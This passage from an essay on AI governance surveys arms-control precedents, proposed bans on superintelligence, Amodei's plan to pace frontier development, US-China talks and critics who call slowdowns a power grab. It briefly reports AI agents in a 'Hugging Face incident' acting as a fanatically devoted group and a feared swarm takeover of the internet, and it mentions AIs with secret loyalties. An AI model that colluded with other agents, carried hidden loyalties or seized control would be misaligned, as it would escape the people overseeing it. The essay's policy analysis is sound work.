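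Such arrangements can also fail, as this treaty did when the United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking it. The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Treaties therefore seem to need verification, which is harder for AI than for missiles. Inspectors can count chips and measure a building's electricity use, but they also need to know what the chips are computing, and companies and armies will not want to show them.

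The best argument for concentrated power is that someone must punish states that break the rules meant to prevent catastrophe. Enforcers weaker than the offending state can't make it comply, but if they are stronger, people need protection from them. The enforcers needn't answer to a single ruler, though. A coalition can be stronger than each of its members, and the members can restrain one another, just as the police force in a well-run city can restrain any one officer.

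Coalitions whose members hold vetoes often fail to act, as the United Nations Security Council frequently has. That may be acceptable when a veto stops a dangerous project from starting, but it is much worse when the danger is already under way and safety depends on quick agreement to act. If the state violating a treaty has nuclear weapons, even a very large coalition may decide that enforcing the treaty would be more dangerous than the violation. A world government would have some of these serious problems too, because somebody would have to make the nuclear powers join it.

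Checks inside an AI project can help even without agreement between states. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train AIs to refuse to help anyone take power illegally, including the developer's own leaders, and to let outside experts look for secret loyalties. They would also give several institutions access to the most powerful capabilities, so that no small group has them to itself. How well these checks work depends on who can override them. An AI project could have excellent checks on its engineers and none on its chief executive. Similarly, in the United States, two officers must act together to launch a nuclear missile from a silo, but the president can order a launch without anyone else's approval.

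### Bans and requests for brakes

The most far-reaching plans would forbid superintelligence, at least for now. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks, called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. More than 50,000 people had signed the call when the AI Safety Newsletter reported it. The next month, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a full draft treaty. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limited the computing power anyone could use to train an AI, tracked specialised chips, and banned research that would bring superintelligence closer or make cheating easier to hide. The researchers accept that the United States would lose its technological lead, that inspections might leak secrets, and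 that industry would pay heavily.

The main advantage of this treaty over a monopoly is that no one would have a superintelligence to control. The power would lie with the states that ran the inspections and decided when to lift the ban. They could check each other, but smaller countries would have little influence over either of them. If they never agreed that superintelligence was safe, they would also have decided a large part of the future. Still, a later generation could let the ban lapse, whereas it couldn't undo extinction and might not be able to overthrow a dictator with an army of machines.

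Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed something similar for the United States in September 2026, when they introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until Congress had passed comprehensive regulations. American courts and voters could check whoever enforced the act, but they have no authority over laboratories in other countries.

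Employees of the leading AI companies asked for much less that July, in an open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*. The Next Web reported in *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* that the first signatories included chief executives and chief scientists. They wanted the US government to back work with other countries on the technology and institutions that would let people "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Mowshowitz, who endorsed the letter, stressed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they were asking for the ability to slow down later, not for an immediate slowdown. They didn't say who should decide when to slow down, which made it easier for people who disagree about AI to sign but left open the question that matters most for the concentration of power.

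### Amodei's plan

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down: AI has begun to speed up its own development, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident behaved as a fanatically devoted group. He fears a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He thinks the 2023 calls for a slowdown made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour, but he believes an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

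Amodei proposes that independent evaluators work inside each company with the same kind of access as employees, as supervisors sometimes do in banks. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, with government support where the law would otherwise prevent such agreements. Democratic governments would also try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to having these evaluators, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

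Embedded evaluators would gain information but no power to overrule anyone, which makes them an unthreatening but possibly weak check. During December's debate over Amodei's plans, Mowshowitz wrote in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies were not giving evaluators all the access they had promised because they had trade secrets to protect.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and broader limits on the pace of development. The law would give the government the power to block models that independent testers found unsafe, according to *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams, 2026). No one could use a powerful new model to develop its successor until a waiting period had passed, perhaps 60 to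 90 days. Anthropic says it already waits 14 days, and it has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

Amodei rejects a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he thinks companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks companies can do this. If Amodei is wrong about that, a 90-day wait would only postpone the catastrophe.

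The agency that approved models would gain the most power under Amodei's plan. States would still be largely free to pass stricter laws, and people harmed by an AI could sue its maker even if the maker had obeyed every regulation. These checks would do little to stop the agency from being too strict or favoring a president's friends over his critics. But the federal government already has some of this power. Fortune reported that Anthropic withdrew two of its models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI delayed the full release of one of its models after officials became concerned about what it could do. A law with published standards and appeals to a court might therefore limit officials as well as companies.

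### Washington and Beijing

The White House preferred a voluntary arrangement. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord gives no agency the power to stop a project, so it adds little to the state's power. It also does little to reduce the companies' power, because their directors can ignore an auditor without breaking any law.

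Trump and Xi Jinping also agreed to hold talks about what the Trump administration calls "superintelligence". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release, and that they had agreed to set up a direct channel to warn each other about serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After the leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. China's state news agency reported that Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

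These talks are useful because they don't require either side to submit to the other, and an early warning could prevent an accidental war. But neither government can yet verify what the other says. An agreement to keep humans involved also doesn't settle which humans, and human control wouldn't protect people from a general who personally approves every strike by an obedient army of machines.

More ambitious agreements look unlikely for now. On the same day, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States would oppose any "globalist regulation" of what he calls superintelligence (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). Domestic legislation may have better prospects because the Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, though they may still meet resistance from the White House (Stanton, *Anthropic CEO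 names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, 2026).

### Is slowing down a power grab?

Many critics think the companies calling for a slowdown would profit from it. David Bellamy, a researcher at an institute in the United Arab Emirates that develops open-source AI, said in WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) that an industry-wide freeze would let whoever had the strongest model dominate the market. He estimated that his institute was about six months behind. Four customers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies illegally agreed to slow development. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf agrees with Amodei that competition for profit makes AI more dangerous, but he points out that Amodei's company is currently winning, and he doesn't want Amodei to decide the pace.

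*Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, questions whether the evaluators would be independent, since Anthropic is paying one of them, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Chinese state-run *Global Times* accusing Amodei of trying to curb China's AI and preserve an American monopoly.

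These critics are describing different kinds of power. A company that gains customers because its rivals had to stop has an unfair advantage, which competition law exists partly to prevent. A company that can ignore courts and governments is far more dangerous. The first kind of power can lead to the second, especially when the product is useful for hacking and war, but reducing the risk of catastrophe could still justify a somewhat less competitive market. Allowing ten companies to race would also do little to protect people from domination if the winner ended up with the same power.

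How much a slowdown concentrates power depends heavily on its design. Stopping only the leaders would let smaller developers catch up, while freezing everyone would preserve the leaders' advantage until the freeze ended. Rules that apply only to the largest training runs would spare most small firms, but some of those firms would then become the ones to worry about. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* describes Elon Musk's suggestion that rivals examine each other's models before release. That would spread the power to check models among competitors, but they could use it to delay each other or quietly agree to approve everything.

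David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has argued that if Anthropic and OpenAI really believe their unreleased models are dangerous, they can simply agree not to build superintelligence, without asking for special treatment. Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), gives the usual answer, that no company can risk slowing down alone. Anthropic's six-week delay shows that a company can slow down a little, but not that one could stop for years while its rivals continued. The lawsuit shows that companies risk legal trouble if they stop together without the government's permission.

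The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam complains in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) that Amodei devotes pages to aligning AI and none to aligning the officials who would have a kill switch over it. People have worked on aligning officials for centuries, using elections, courts, a free press and limited terms of office. These often fail, but they have a better record than attempts to align a superintelligence. They also rely on officials needing other people's cooperation, and Davidson and his colleagues fear AI could remove that need. Any agency with a kill switch should therefore be one of the last to replace its staff with obedient AI.

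Other critics think Amodei wants too little control. Andrew Yoon, of the nonprofit CivAI, told reporters that nothing in the plan would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, argue that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, so official approval could make companies look respectable while they carried on as before. If so, a new agency would concentrate power further without providing much protection.

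Charlie Bullock, of the legal research organisation LawAI, likes many of Amodei's proposals but doesn't trust Anthropic to support them. He says the only federal bill the company has backed was an industry draft that would have overridden some state laws and restricted the government's ability to block dangerous models. As a test, he suggests writing the strong bill that Amodei's essay describes and asking Anthropic to say publicly whether it supports it.
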